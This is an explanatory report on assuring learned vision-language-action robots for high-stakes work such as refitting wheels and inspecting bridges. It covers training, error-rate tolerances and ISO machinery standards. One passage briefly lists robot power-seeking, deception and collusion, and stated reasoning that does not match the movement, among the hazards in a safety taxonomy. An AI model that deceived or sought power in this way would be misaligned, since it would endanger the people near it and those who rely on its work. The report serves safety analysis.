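# Assuring Learned Generalist Robots for High-Stakes Physical Work

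## What is a learned generalist robot, and what does it mean to assure one?

A learned generalist robot is a robot whose behaviour comes mainly from one trained model that accepts many different task instructions, usually in ordinary language. Its owner can ask it to fold shirts in the morning and empty the dishwasher in the afternoon without anyone writing a new program. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines such a robot by its inputs, which are a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor, and its outputs, which are changes in the world. The paper lists car repair, infrastructure inspection, cooking and laundry among the tasks that one system might do.

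Assuring a robot means using evidence to justify confidence that it is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. Engineers know how to do this for the industrial robots that weld and bolt cars together, but their methods depend on properties of those machines, some of which learned generalist robots lack. Following a single instruction through a learned robot is the easiest way to see which properties are missing.

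### From an instruction to a motor command

The usual design is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a text instruction into robot movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in detail, a model from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its developers tried it on chores such as folding laundry and making espresso, so the wheel-tightening example here only illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a robot with this model stands beside a car, a wheel already hangs on its studs, and a mechanic types "tighten the wheel nuts".

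1. The robot's computer collects the inputs. Up to four cameras (front, both wrists, sometimes rear) supply the current picture and up to six earlier ones at one-second intervals, and the joints supply their positions.
2. A planning model turns the instruction into the next small subtask, say "pick up the wrench". An image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the socket on the first nut.
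3. The backbone, a network of about 4 billion parameters that relates pictures to words, converts all of this into an internal numerical representation.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the movement by flow matching. In this procedure, as *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains, generation starts from random noise, and the network reshapes the noise step by step into a short run of future actions. π0.7 takes five such steps and ends with 50 successive commands.
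5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these commands, with a simple controller driving each joint towards its target, and then moves on to a fresh run computed from newer images. At 50 commands a second, the plan changes every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

The inputs in this loop are pictures and joint positions, and the outputs are target positions. None of these measures torque, the turning force on a nut, which determines how tight it is. A tight nut and a nearly tight nut look the same. Unless engineers add a torque sensor or give the robot a wrench that stops at the right torque, the model can reproduce the look of tightening but little more. Sinha and colleagues make the general point about hardware that a robot cannot reason about hazards its sensors do not detect. For example, a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

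### How the model learns

Developers rarely start from nothing. They take a vision-language model that somebody has already trained on pictures and text, mostly from the web, and this gives the robot its association between the words "wheel nut" and a small hexagonal object. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a model of this kind. Developers then train the network on recordings of robots at work, typically with a person demonstrating the task through the robot's own arms. Each moment of a recording yields one example: what the sensors registered, what the instruction was, and which actions followed. Training adjusts the parameters θ so as to maximise

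$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

Here π_θ is the policy (the rule that chooses the next action), a is the recorded run of actions, o the recent observations, C the instruction with any other context, and D the collection of recordings. Training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the observations and context. (With flow matching, it optimises an approximate lower bound on this quantity.) The formula has no term for whether the nut ended up tight or whether a bystander was injured. Those outcomes affect training only through the choice of recordings and the labels on them.

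The labels matter because π0.7 also learns from failed attempts, runs by earlier models, first-person videos of people and web material such as questions about pictures. A model trained on such a mixture without them averages good and bad ways of doing the job. Ai and colleagues therefore have people score each recording for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain a mistake. At run time the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This steers the model towards the best-rated behaviour in its data but doesn't guarantee it. The ratings also depend on what a human annotator could notice, so a recording that leaves one wheel nut at half its specified torque might well earn a 5.

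Ai and colleagues point out that when a robot has always done the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often repeat that action even when instructed to do something else. They test for this by asking for the reverse of a familiar chore, with dishes put in the trash and trash in the dish bin, and report that π0.7 does better than its predecessors. A workshop model trained on a thousand recordings of fitting nuts and only a few of removing them would need the same test.

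### What the conventional robot lets an assessor assume

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines an industrial robot in its vocabulary, ISO 8373, as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator for use in an industrial environment, and counts the means of programming it as part of the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a first generation of robots, from the 1950s to the 1970s, that repeated fixed motions with no sensory feedback, and a second that added cameras and force sensors but reacted to them through if-then rules. In both generations, a person wrote the motions or rules. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of explicit programming does well in structured and predictable settings. However, a new task requires new programming.

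A robot that does one fixed task is easier to assess for safety. A wheel-bolting robot on an assembly line meets the same wheel in the same place and runs the same program, usually behind a fence. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, sets out the steps in order: identify the likely users, identify the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, list each hazard, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. The steps from listing hazards onward depend on knowing the intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the wheel-bolting robot, someone can write the intended use on one page before the assessment begins.

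The user of a learned generalist robot specifies the task at the moment of use, and does so incompletely. "Tighten the wheel nuts" leaves out the torque, the order of the nuts, and whether anyone is still under the car. In a household example from Sinha and colleagues, a person who asks for a clean kitchen also expects, without saying so, that the robot will not mix bleach and ammonia. The model has to supply the missing requirements from its training, and the assessor cannot know in advance which ones will be missing.

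Reading the code does not help much either. A VLA's code describes how numbers flow through the network, but its behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and no engineer can tell from them what the arm will do when a nut goes on cross-threaded. Researchers have begun linking activations inside robot models to recognisable concepts, but Sinha and colleagues call this work nascent. A robotics team that adopts somebody else's backbone also seldom has access to its training data. It is hard to tell whether a situation lies outside that data, because it is unclear what data drawn from the internet would exclude. Ai and colleagues know their own robot data and still find it hard to quantify how novel their test instructions are. Because the model generates each movement from random noise, two runs from the same starting scene can also differ. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026)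 cites the test suite VLATest as evidence that these models are sensitive, and therefore doubts that they can meet the repeatability that factories expect.

A generalist robot also has to handle a wide range of situations, including new combinations of familiar objects. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot moving a desk lamp. It has handled lamps and glassware before, but the lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. Moving the lamp drags the pitcher to the floor, even though the arm touches nothing else. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, conclude that nobody can exhaustively specify or test such open-ended combinations of tasks and surroundings in advance.

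That conclusion is right for a home but too strong for some workplaces. A garage can limit the robot to one bay, a dozen car models and a fixed menu of instructions, so that an assessor can list much of what it will face. The assessor still won't have a readable program to inspect. Commercial pressure also works against such limits. In its announcement, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence advertises the model's ability to perform tasks absent from its training data, which no assessor would have had on the list.

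### The vocabulary of assurance

The definitions of hazard, risk and safety below follow the ISO/IEC guide, which defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition of assurance fits ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), whose vocabulary for systems and software builds on claims supported by argument and evidence. The other definitions follow ordinary engineering usage.

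| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A wheel nut that is still loose |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | The chance that a wheel comes off in traffic, taken together with how bad the crash would be |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | The remaining chance of a lost wheel is one that society accepts from a garage |
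| Reliability | How dependably a system does its required task under stated conditions | The share of wheels on which the robot tightens every nut correctly |
| Verification | Checking that a system meets its stated requirements | A technician measures the torque on test wheels against the specification |
| Validation | Checking that meeting those requirements makes the system fit for its real use | A road trial shows that wheels tightened to the specification stay tight on worn and rusty cars too |
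| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or person meets a given standard | An accredited body certifies the robot's emergency stop |
| Assurance | Justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use | A garage owner can produce the argument and the records that justify letting the robot refit wheels |

People often confuse these terms, usually in ways that make the robot seem better assured than it is. A certificate for the emergency stop is useful, but it doesn't cover the robot's work on the wheel nuts. A robot can also pass verification in full against a specification that left out rusty cars. Tsai and colleagues similarly observe that an action that passes a check during operation has satisfied one representation of the requirement, on the evidence available at that time, and the physical outcome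 may still differ.

ISO/IEC warn that the public takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, whereas it properly means protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. The two meanings are nearly the same for the line robot, because a competent team can recognise almost all of its hazards. But when a robot takes any instruction, most of its hazards may be unrecognised.

In practice, the most common mismatch is between reliability and safety. Suppose two robots fit wheels in a garage. The first tightens every nut to the specified torque on every car, including one whose owner has brought wheels that do not fit the hub. It has followed its instruction without a failure, but that car is dangerous. The second robot fails to finish every third wheel. Each time, it leaves the car on its stand, marks the wheel as unfinished and calls a mechanic. It is very unreliable, but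 no car leaves with an unsafe wheel.

The second robot is safe only because of how it abandons the task. Tsai and colleagues want the protection to hold even when the task fails, and stress that an abandoned task can leave a robot gripping a load or a process half done. Unlike a badly folded shirt, a half-tightened wheel turns a reliability problem into a safety problem if nobody notices it. This can happen when the robot moves on to the next car with nothing to show that the job is incomplete.

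### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues sort the dangers of generalist robots into three groups: contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider situation; misalignment, where the robot acts against people's values although the user meant well; and adversarial actors. Within contextual hazards, they draw the distinction that matters most for assurance.

Robotics has traditionally focused on physical safety, which means avoiding collisions, excessive force on a person, falls, and dropped objects. It can be defined precisely as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. Control theorists have used this definition for decades, including in methods that block a movement before it leads to an unsafe state. Semantic safety concerns harm that depends on what things are and mean. For example, a robot should not serve peanuts to a person with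 a peanut allergy, give a one-year-old a whole blueberry, or drape a blanket over a heater. A robot can't identify these hazards from the positions of objects alone, and nobody can list all the rules for avoiding them.

It was also unclear how to give a machine even one of them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because the laws are in English, and nobody knew how to program English. With language models, developers can now put a "constitution" of plain-language rules at the start of a prompt. Sermanet and colleagues built a set of tests called ASIMOV to measure whether the model's judgements then agree with human ones. Automatically rewriting one machine-generated constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Those figures are from early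 2025, but a more lasting limitation is that question-and-answer tests measure whether a model can recognise a danger, not what the arm does. Sinha and colleagues separate judgement from action in their account of misalignment: the plan may be wrong, the plan may be right but the hand may crush a bag of crisps, or the stated reasoning may not match the movement.

The taxonomy also lists as a problem people feeling unsafe near a robot because they cannot predict it. The rest covers offensive gestures, power-seeking, deception and collusion by robots, and misuse, hacking and spying by people.

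Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the border between physical and semantic safety is not sharp. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian along the street because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planner chose to pull over, normally the cautious choice, instead of staying put. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe a spectrum with two axes, how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between the violation and the harm, and semantic violations score high on both.

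For repair and inspection, the two axes separate. A loose wheel nut is a physical state of the car that an engineer can express as a number, and recognising it as dangerous doesn't require a subtle grasp of meaning, so the formal definition places it under physical safety. But the harm occurs days later, away from the robot, and a system that monitors only for collisions and excessive force has nothing to detect while the robot works. Inspection fits the scheme even less well. A robot that reports a cracked girder as sound has not moved, touched or altered anything. The harm occurs because people rely on the report and keep the bridge open.

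## How do the consequences of a mistake differ between household and high-stakes tasks?

Some of the harm a robot can do happens while it works, as when its arm hits a child or drops a pan on someone's foot. The rest comes from latent defects, which are faults in finished work that cause no harm until later. A wheel nut tightened to half the required torque is one example, and a crack missing from an inspection report has the same effect.

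Emergency stops, fences and force limits protect people only while they are in the same place as the robot, so they do nothing about a wheel nut the robot left loose. Because a latent defect like this does harm only after a delay, somebody may find it before it hurts anyone, a chance nobody gets with a swinging robot arm.

### Three tasks compared

| | Loading a dishwasher | Refitting a car wheel | Inspecting a steel bridge member |
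|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible result | A broken glass, a cut hand | A fatal crash | A collapse with many deaths |
| People exposed | The household | The car's occupants, other drivers, pedestrians | Everyone who crosses or passes underneath |
| Can someone undo the error? | Yes, by rewashing or replacing a dish | Yes, until the wheel comes off | Yes, if another inspector looks before the member fails |
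| When it shows | At the latest when someone unloads the machine | Days to months later | Often years later |
| Does one model's error repeat across a fleet? | Yes, but thousands of owners notice at once | Yes, and many cars may leave before the first wheel is lost | Yes, with the same blind spot on every bridge |

The last two rows matter most in combination. Sinha and colleagues expect thousands of generalist robots to operate across homes and city infrastructure, and many of them will run copies of one model. An unsafe behavior in that model can endanger customers at every garage that uses it, whereas a mechanic's bad habit endangers only the customers of one garage.

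Suppose a fleet of robots refits a million wheels a year, or about 83,000 a month, and a software update makes it leave one wheel in a hundred loose. After a month, about 830 loose wheels would be on the road, perhaps without an accident yet to alert anyone. The same fault in a dishwasher robot would bring the manufacturer many complaints by the next morning. A shared model lets one corrected update reach every robot, but the update doesn't tighten the wheels on the 830 cars that have already left.

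### The line runs between tasks, not between places

Mistakes in household tasks can kill, so regulators can't judge a robot's risk by whether it works in a home or a workplace. Mixing bleach with ammonia releases toxic gas. A robot that knocks the knob of a gas hob and leaves it slightly open creates a latent defect as dangerous as a loose wheel. Feeding an infant is high-stakes whenever the food could block the child's airway. Even running the dishwasher is low-stakes only if the robot doesn't leave a detergent capsule where a toddler can reach it.

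When a factory robot sorts plastic covers by colour behind a fence, even frequent mistakes lead only to some rework. If the robot instead sorts bolts of two strength grades for brake assemblies, the task becomes high-stakes, even though the movements are almost the same.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests robot models on pairs of simulated scenes in kitchens, offices and apartments. The scenes in each pair have the same layout and require the same skill, and only the meaning of an object differs. In one pair, the robot inserts something into either a harmless slot or a power socket. In another, it puts a power bank on either a tray or a cooktop. The hazards fall into seven categories (food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity), all of which can occur in an ordinary home.

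Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on only the safe scenes, with no dangerous instructions. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed the dangerous versions more often. A physical robot arm showed the same pattern. The researchers also tried training on equal proportions of refusal examples and safe demonstrations. Where the safe and dangerous scenes were easy to confuse in appearance or wording, the models learned to match surface patterns instead of understanding the danger. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but it suggests that learning how to perform a movement does not teach a model when to perform it. A household robot may therefore move from low-stakes to high-stakes work several times while cooking one meal, using the same arm movements for both.

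### A crack that inspectors missed for years

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis. Its two main spans are steel arches. A box-shaped steel beam called a tie girder runs along each side and holds the feet of the arch together, as a string holds a bow. On 11 May 2021, inspectors from Michael Baker International who had come to look at the hanger cables saw that one tie girder had broken through on its top and outer side, and officials closed the bridge.

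*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) traced the break to two weld repairs that the fabricator had made before the bridge opened in about 1973. Hydrogen in the weld metal cracked both repairs, most likely within hours. One crack was 6¾ inches (17 cm) long. The other was 8 inches (20 cm) long and ran almost all the way through a plate 1⅜ inches (35 mm) thick. The fabricator's quality control missed both cracks, and so did an ultrasonic survey in 1982, although it found a much smaller flaw in the same weld and recorded it as acceptable.

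The two cracks then stayed as they were for many years, until the girder broke in three stages:

1. A fracture started from the lower crack and stopped at the upper one. It did not reach the outer face of the girder, so nobody looking from outside could have seen it.
2. A second fracture ran upward from the upper crack and broke through the outer face. This is probably what a kayaker's photograph of 2016 and a drone video of May 2019 show.
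3. Some time after the 2019 video, a third fracture cut through the rest of the side plate and into the top.

Santosuosso and colleagues conclude that inspectors overlooked the visible crack for at least three years and possibly more than five. By the end, the bridge's weight alone stressed the remaining steel to about 88,000 pounds per square inch, up from 40,000 in the sound girder. The plates yield at about 110,000. Traffic added to the stress, with nearly 40,000 vehicles a day according to WREG, a Memphis television station, or about 60,000 according to *I-40 Bridge Phase 1 Repair Completed only Two Weeks after Fracture*, from the American Institute of Steel Construction. Lorie Tudor, the director of the Arkansas Department of Transportation, believed the fracture could have become a "catastrophic event", according to DroneDJ's *Damning drone video reveals I-40 Memphis bridge damage years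 before shutdown* (2021). The damage turned out to be financial, and Tudor (2022), in *National Roadshow Series*, puts the cost at $10 million and says the bridge reopened on 2 August, twelve weeks after it closed.

The blame is partly in dispute. ARDOT (2021) announced that one employee had carried out both the 2019 and 2020 inspections incorrectly, and dismissed him. The Evening Times' *Bridge crack study concluded* reports that he apparently missed the crack in five annual inspections. The inspector replied that safety concerns about the inspection equipment had kept him from seeing the fracture, but the department rejected that defence, according to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*. On either account, the department sent the same man back to the same girder, and he again did not find the crack. It now has to rotate its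 inspectors at least every other year. If a fleet of inspection robots shared one model, every bridge would in effect have the same inspector every time, and swapping one robot for another would not count as rotation.

The drone video shows that a robot can collect excellent pictures and still do only part of an inspection. Michael Baker's staff shot the video while inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, and it recorded the crack two years before anyone acted on it.

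### Wheels that come off after servicing

One near miss cannot show how often wheels come off, but Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) publishes counts for vehicles of 8 tonnes or more and buses with room for at least 30 people. MLIT's *令和６年度大型車の車輪脱落事故発生状況と傾向分析について* (2025) lists 120 accidents in the year to March 2025 in which such a vehicle lost a wheel because nuts came off or bolts broke. Three of the accidents injured someone. The ministry's earlier tally, *車輪脱落事故発生状況*, lists 142 accidents for the previous year, of which two caused injuries, one of them fatal. Over ten years, the two documents add up to 1,013 accidents, 24 of them with injuries, or about one injury accident for every 42 wheel losses.

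The delay is also well documented. In 54 of the 120 cases the wheel came off within a month of its last refitting, and in another 30 during the second month. Tyre changes and similar jobs preceded 83% of the losses. One truck lost a rear wheel two days and about 700 km after its operator had fitted winter tyres. The investigators suspected that poor lubrication or poor tightening had kept the nuts from clamping the wheel hard enough.

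Lubrication matters because torque measures clamping force only indirectly. A tightened nut stretches the bolt slightly, and the stretched bolt presses the wheel against the hub. On a rusty or dry thread, friction uses up much of the turning effort, so the wrench can click at the specified torque while the wheel is still under-clamped. TRL, the British transport research laboratory, notes that wheels come off even when an observer has verified the tightening. Any joint that will not hold therefore has to count as a refitting error, even if every nut is at the right torque. Of the shortcomings that MLIT lists, 31% concern upkeep after the job, such as failing to retighten the nuts, and perfect fitting would not have prevented them.

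British figures are older and rougher. A minister told Parliament that an estimated five or six fatal lorry accidents a year involved a detached wheel (Hansard, 1996). Another minister said that figures for deaths and injuries from wheel loss were not available, because nobody routinely collected data on the specific causes of accidents (Hansard, 1997). A government report the following year suggested up to 2,000 incidents annually, according to *Lost-wheel surveys spark industry row* (Nash, 1998). These figures come from different surveys, but together they suggest that perhaps one incident in several hundred is fatal. The trade journal Transport Engineer also reports that most detachments cause only damage. The typical lost wheel therefore hurts nobody, in Britain or in Japan, and the case for caution depends on how many wheels come off.

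### How many errors are tolerable?

A product of four numbers gives a rough estimate of the harm:

$$H = N \times p_e \times p_u \times p_h$$

H is the number of people seriously injured per year and N the number of tasks per year. The chance that a task contains an error is p_e, the chance that the error goes unnoticed is p_u, and the chance that an unnoticed error seriously injures someone is p_h. If T is the largest yearly harm that society will tolerate, the error rate must satisfy

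$$p_e \le \frac{T}{N \times p_u \times p_h}$$

In this illustrative example, a fleet refits 1,000,000 wheels a year. One error in ten goes unnoticed (p_u = 0.1), one unnoticed error in a hundred seriously injures someone (p_h = 0.01), and the tolerance is 0.1 serious injuries a year, or one every ten years. The error rate per wheel, p_e, can then be at most 0.1 / (1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01), or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the fleet gets 100 wheels wrong a year, 10 of them leave the garage unnoticed, and 0.1 serious injuries are expected.

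The same tolerance allows far more errors when robots load 1,000,000 dishwashers a year. Under the pessimistic assumptions that nobody ever notices an error (p_u = 1) and that one error in a million seriously injures someone, the highest acceptable error rate is 0.1 / (1,000,000 × 1 × 0.000001), or 1 in 10. The robots could load 100,000 dishwashers incorrectly each year and be as safe, by this measure, as the wheel fleet with its 100 bad wheels.

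*The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), from the Physical AI Safety Institute, states that researchers typically report success rates of around 80–90% for robot models in controlled benchmarks. Even at 90%, the failure rate would meet the dishwasher limit but would be a thousand times the wheel limit, which would also take tens of thousands of faultless trials to demonstrate. The institute is fairly relaxed about failure rates of this size, since developers will have to bring them down before anyone buys the product. That argument is persuasive for dishwashers, because owners see the dirty plates, but much weaker for wheels, because a customer cannot tell whether a wheel is properly clamped. A robot that leaves one wheel in a thousand loose could therefore sell very well for quite a while.

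The least certain input is p_h. Because the formula is a simple product, a tenfold error in p_h moves the limit tenfold:

| Limit on p_e | p_h ten times lower | p_h as assumed | p_h ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel refits | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dishwasher loads | No limit: every load could go wrong | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The Japanese counts allow a partial check of the 0.01 figure for p_h. For a wheel, p_h is the chance that an unnoticed error makes the wheel come off, multiplied by the chance that a detached wheel seriously injures someone. The second factor is about 0.024 if every injury counts as serious. A p_h of 0.01 then implies that some 40% of unnoticed errors make the wheel come off, which looks too pessimistic. If 5% did, p_h would be about 0.0012 and the limit would relax to roughly 1 in 1,200.

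Heavy trucks are also an imperfect guide to cars, which have fewer nuts per wheel and no twin rear wheels. The value of p_h is known only to within about a factor of ten either way.

If the robot checks its own work with the model that did the work, it may overlook exactly the errors it makes. In the worst case, p_u rises to 1 and the limit tightens to 1 in 100,000. Outside checks can lower p_u. For example, Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *今年も現場で！車輪脱落事故防止啓発活動* (2026) describes truck makers at a motorway service area demonstrating a wheel-nut sensor that warns the driver when the nuts loosen.

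For a bridge inspection, p_e is the chance that the member is cracked times the chance that the robot misses the crack. When bridges are sound, p_e is low even if the robot inspects them poorly, so a long record without accidents is weak evidence that the inspections work. Because a collapse injures many people at once, p_h has to become the expected number of injuries per unnoticed error.

### Who sets the tolerance?

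The formula does not determine T, so someone has to choose it. That could be the robot's manufacturer, the garage owner, an insurer or a public authority, and their interests differ. The garage owner saves on wages, while part of the risk falls on oncoming drivers who did not choose the garage. Someone who buys a dishwasher robot accepts most of the risk personally, but if the robot also starts using the gas hob, it endangers an upstairs neighbour who has not accepted that risk. Where outsiders bear the risk, a public authority should choose T.

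Authorities seldom specify how many failures are acceptable. MLIT's analysis counts lost wheels and their causes but doesn't set an acceptable number. Machinery standards use performance levels to grade how reliably a safety function, such as an emergency stop, must work, but these levels don't cover how well the robot works on a wheel.

Whoever sets the acceptable number of injuries must also decide whether to limit the total or the rate per refit. If the limit is a total of 0.1 injuries a year, a fleet that grows from one million refits a year to ten million must cut its error rate to 1 in 100,000. If the limit is a rate per refit, the required error rate stays the same and injuries increase with the number of refits. But if each manufacturer has its own fixed total, ten manufacturers could together cause ten times the harm allowed for one.

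### Is the human error rate the right yardstick?

Many people would skip the argument about T and ask only that the robot do no worse than a person. Society already lets people refit wheels, and keeping out a robot that made fewer mistakes would lead to more deaths. People also fail in ways that a robot need not, such as skipping a step because twenty trucks are waiting. *大型車の車輪脱落事故防止「令和７年度緊急対策」* (2025), from the ministry-led 大型車の車輪脱落事故防止対策に係る連絡会, observes that tyre changes bunch up just after a snow forecast, when mistakes are likely.

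The human rate is hard to find because MLIT reports wheel losses per 10,000 vehicles, and nobody has counted refits. A rough guess is that every heavy vehicle has ten wheels, each refitted twice a year. In Tohoku, the snowy region with the highest rate, 3.5 losses per 10,000 vehicles would then mean about 17 losses and 0.4 injury accidents per million refits. The same guess gives 0.05 injury accidents per million refits in Kanto, the region around Tokyo. The illustrative tolerance of 0.1 falls between the two, so it is not far stricter than what people achieve now, although the Japanese figures include minor injuries.

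It is also unclear which humans to compare with. Vehicle operators had done the refitting in 52% of the Japanese wheel losses, tyre shops in 27% and repair garages in 13%. The minutes of the ministry's expert panel, MLIT's *第７回 大型車の車輪脱落事故防止対策に係る調査・分析検討会 議事概要* (2025), record one member's objection that paid professionals therefore accounted for four losses in ten, and that some of them had not used a torque wrench. Officials replied that they already use audits and administrative penalties against garages. A robot that matched the average would match a record that the ministry is trying to improve. In Memphis, the man who inspected the girder missed the crack, and a robot only as good as him would have missed it too.

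Robots and human mechanics with the same average error rate can also pose different risks. Different mechanics make different mistakes at different times, and a colleague may catch them. A robot fleet can match their average over a year and still put hundreds of loose wheels on the road in the month after a bad update. The human rate therefore works better as a minimum standard than as a target. A robot that does worse should not refit wheels, and one that does equally well still needs evidence that its errors won't happen all at once.

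Even the minimum requires a measurement that the accident statistics cannot provide. A garage chain could take this measurement without robots by having a second mechanic check the joints on a random sample of wheels that its staff have just refitted.

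## What do current standards and laws demand?

Current robot standards mostly address the danger of a machine hitting, crushing or trapping someone nearby. A company that wants to sell a wheel-fitting robot will find hundreds of pages on how the arm must stop, but almost nothing on how tight it must leave the nuts. Following a standard is usually voluntary. In Europe, however, a machine that meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the law, so manufacturers tend to treat listed standards as mandatory.

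### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

ISO 12100 is a machinery standard that applies the steps of the ISO/IEC guide. The designer first sets the machine's limits: who will use it, for what, in how much space and for how many years. The designer then lists the hazards at every stage of the machine's life, from transport and setting up to cleaning and scrapping. Next, the designer estimates each risk, judging the probability of harm by how often people come near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether they could get out of the way.

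If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it in a set order. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, describes the same order for safety-related electronics: safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the wheel robot, that could mean a lighter arm with rounded edges, then a scanner that stops the arm when a mechanic steps into the bay, then a warning in the manual about loose sleeves. The designer can't skip the first two steps just because a warning is cheaper.

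This procedure allows a designer to list "wheel nut left loose" as a hazard, but its questions about exposure and escape make little sense for a driver on a motorway two weeks later. An assessor who works through the list in the usual way will produce a good account of how the robot could injure a mechanic, but is likely to miss how its faulty work could injure the driver.

### Performance levels

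Many protective devices depend on the machine's controls. A scanner that detects the mechanic can't stop the machine if the relay that should cut the motor power has welded shut. ISO 13849-1 therefore grades each safety function by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. The right-hand column below converts the grades into years between dangerous failures for a robot that runs 4,000 hours a year.

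| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure every |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 to 25 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 25 to 83 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 83 to 250 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,500 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 2,500 to 25,000 years |

Designers can find the level they need by asking whether the injury could be serious, whether people are near the hazard often or for long, and whether they would have little chance of avoiding it. If all three answers are yes, the system needs PL e. For a mechanic who works beside a strong arm all day but could usually step back in time, only the third answer is no, which calls for PL d.

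The designer then has to show that the hardware reaches that level, and part of this is arithmetic. Suppose the stop function has a single channel whose parts fail dangerously once in 100 years on average. With 8,760 hours in a year, the failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{100 \times 8760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

which falls in PL c. Adding a second channel, with each channel checking the other, can bring the function up to PL d, because both would have to fail before anyone noticed the fault in either.

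Even at PL d, safety functions sometimes fail. At the least reliable end of the PL d range, a fleet of 1,000 robots would have about four dangerous failures of a given function each year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failed stop can cause harm only if someone needs it before the fault is found.

### Why a learned policy has no performance level

The calculation behind a performance level has no counterpart for a trained network, so a standard cannot simply require a PL d policy. The units can still be converted. If the robot tightens ten wheels an hour, the illustrative limit of one bad wheel in 10,000 becomes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. That is ten times the highest rate allowed for PL a, the lowest level, so the limit is modest by the standards of safety engineering.

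That calculation deals with random hardware failures, such as relays wearing out at a roughly known rate. ISO/IEC contrast these with systematic failures, which have a definite cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures. A policy that misjudges rusty threads fails systematically. Every copy makes the mistake from its first day, and replacing the computer won't fix it.

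Redundancy doesn't fix the calculation either. A second relay channel helps because the two channels rarely fail at the same moment, but a second copy of the same policy adds cost and little protection because it fails in the same situations as the first.

Conventional software doesn't wear out either, and engineers routinely use it in safety functions. They control its systematic failures by writing a specification, reviewing the code against it and testing each requirement. According to an ISO/IEC report, developers of machine-learned functions rely less on a specification and more on data. The report lists the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour among the obstacles to verification.

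A policy such as π0.7 starts each movement from random noise, so its errors look random and a tester can count them. Counting is the only serious way to measure the error rate, but the result depends on the mix of cars in the test. The rate can change when winter brings in more corroded wheels, whereas the relay's failure rate hardly depends on which car is on the lift.

### Machine learning inside a safety function

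TR 5469 deals with a narrower question than whether a robot works well, namely how engineers can use AI in and around safety functions. It notes that the mature standards in this field do not treat AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. Its scope covers three arrangements:

- AI performs part of the safety function, as when a learned person detector triggers the stop.
- Conventional safety functions surround equipment that AI controls, as when a scanner and a relay guard an arm that a VLA moves.
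- Engineers use AI to develop a safety function.

For learned generalist robots, conventional protection around the learned controller is the easiest of these to assess, because an assessor can grade the scanner and relay without understanding the VLA. But it protects only against what the scanner can measure.

The report also classifies AI technologies by how far engineers can show compliance with existing safety standards, and AI uses by their effect on the system. Where engineers cannot show compliance directly, it proposes choosing the desired properties case by case and setting acceptance criteria for them. It warns about models that continue to learn in service, because their behaviour drifts from what testers examined.

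A technical report sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover the same three arrangements. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the text includes specific details on machine learning. The specification is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the worked examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

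### One robot, several robot standards

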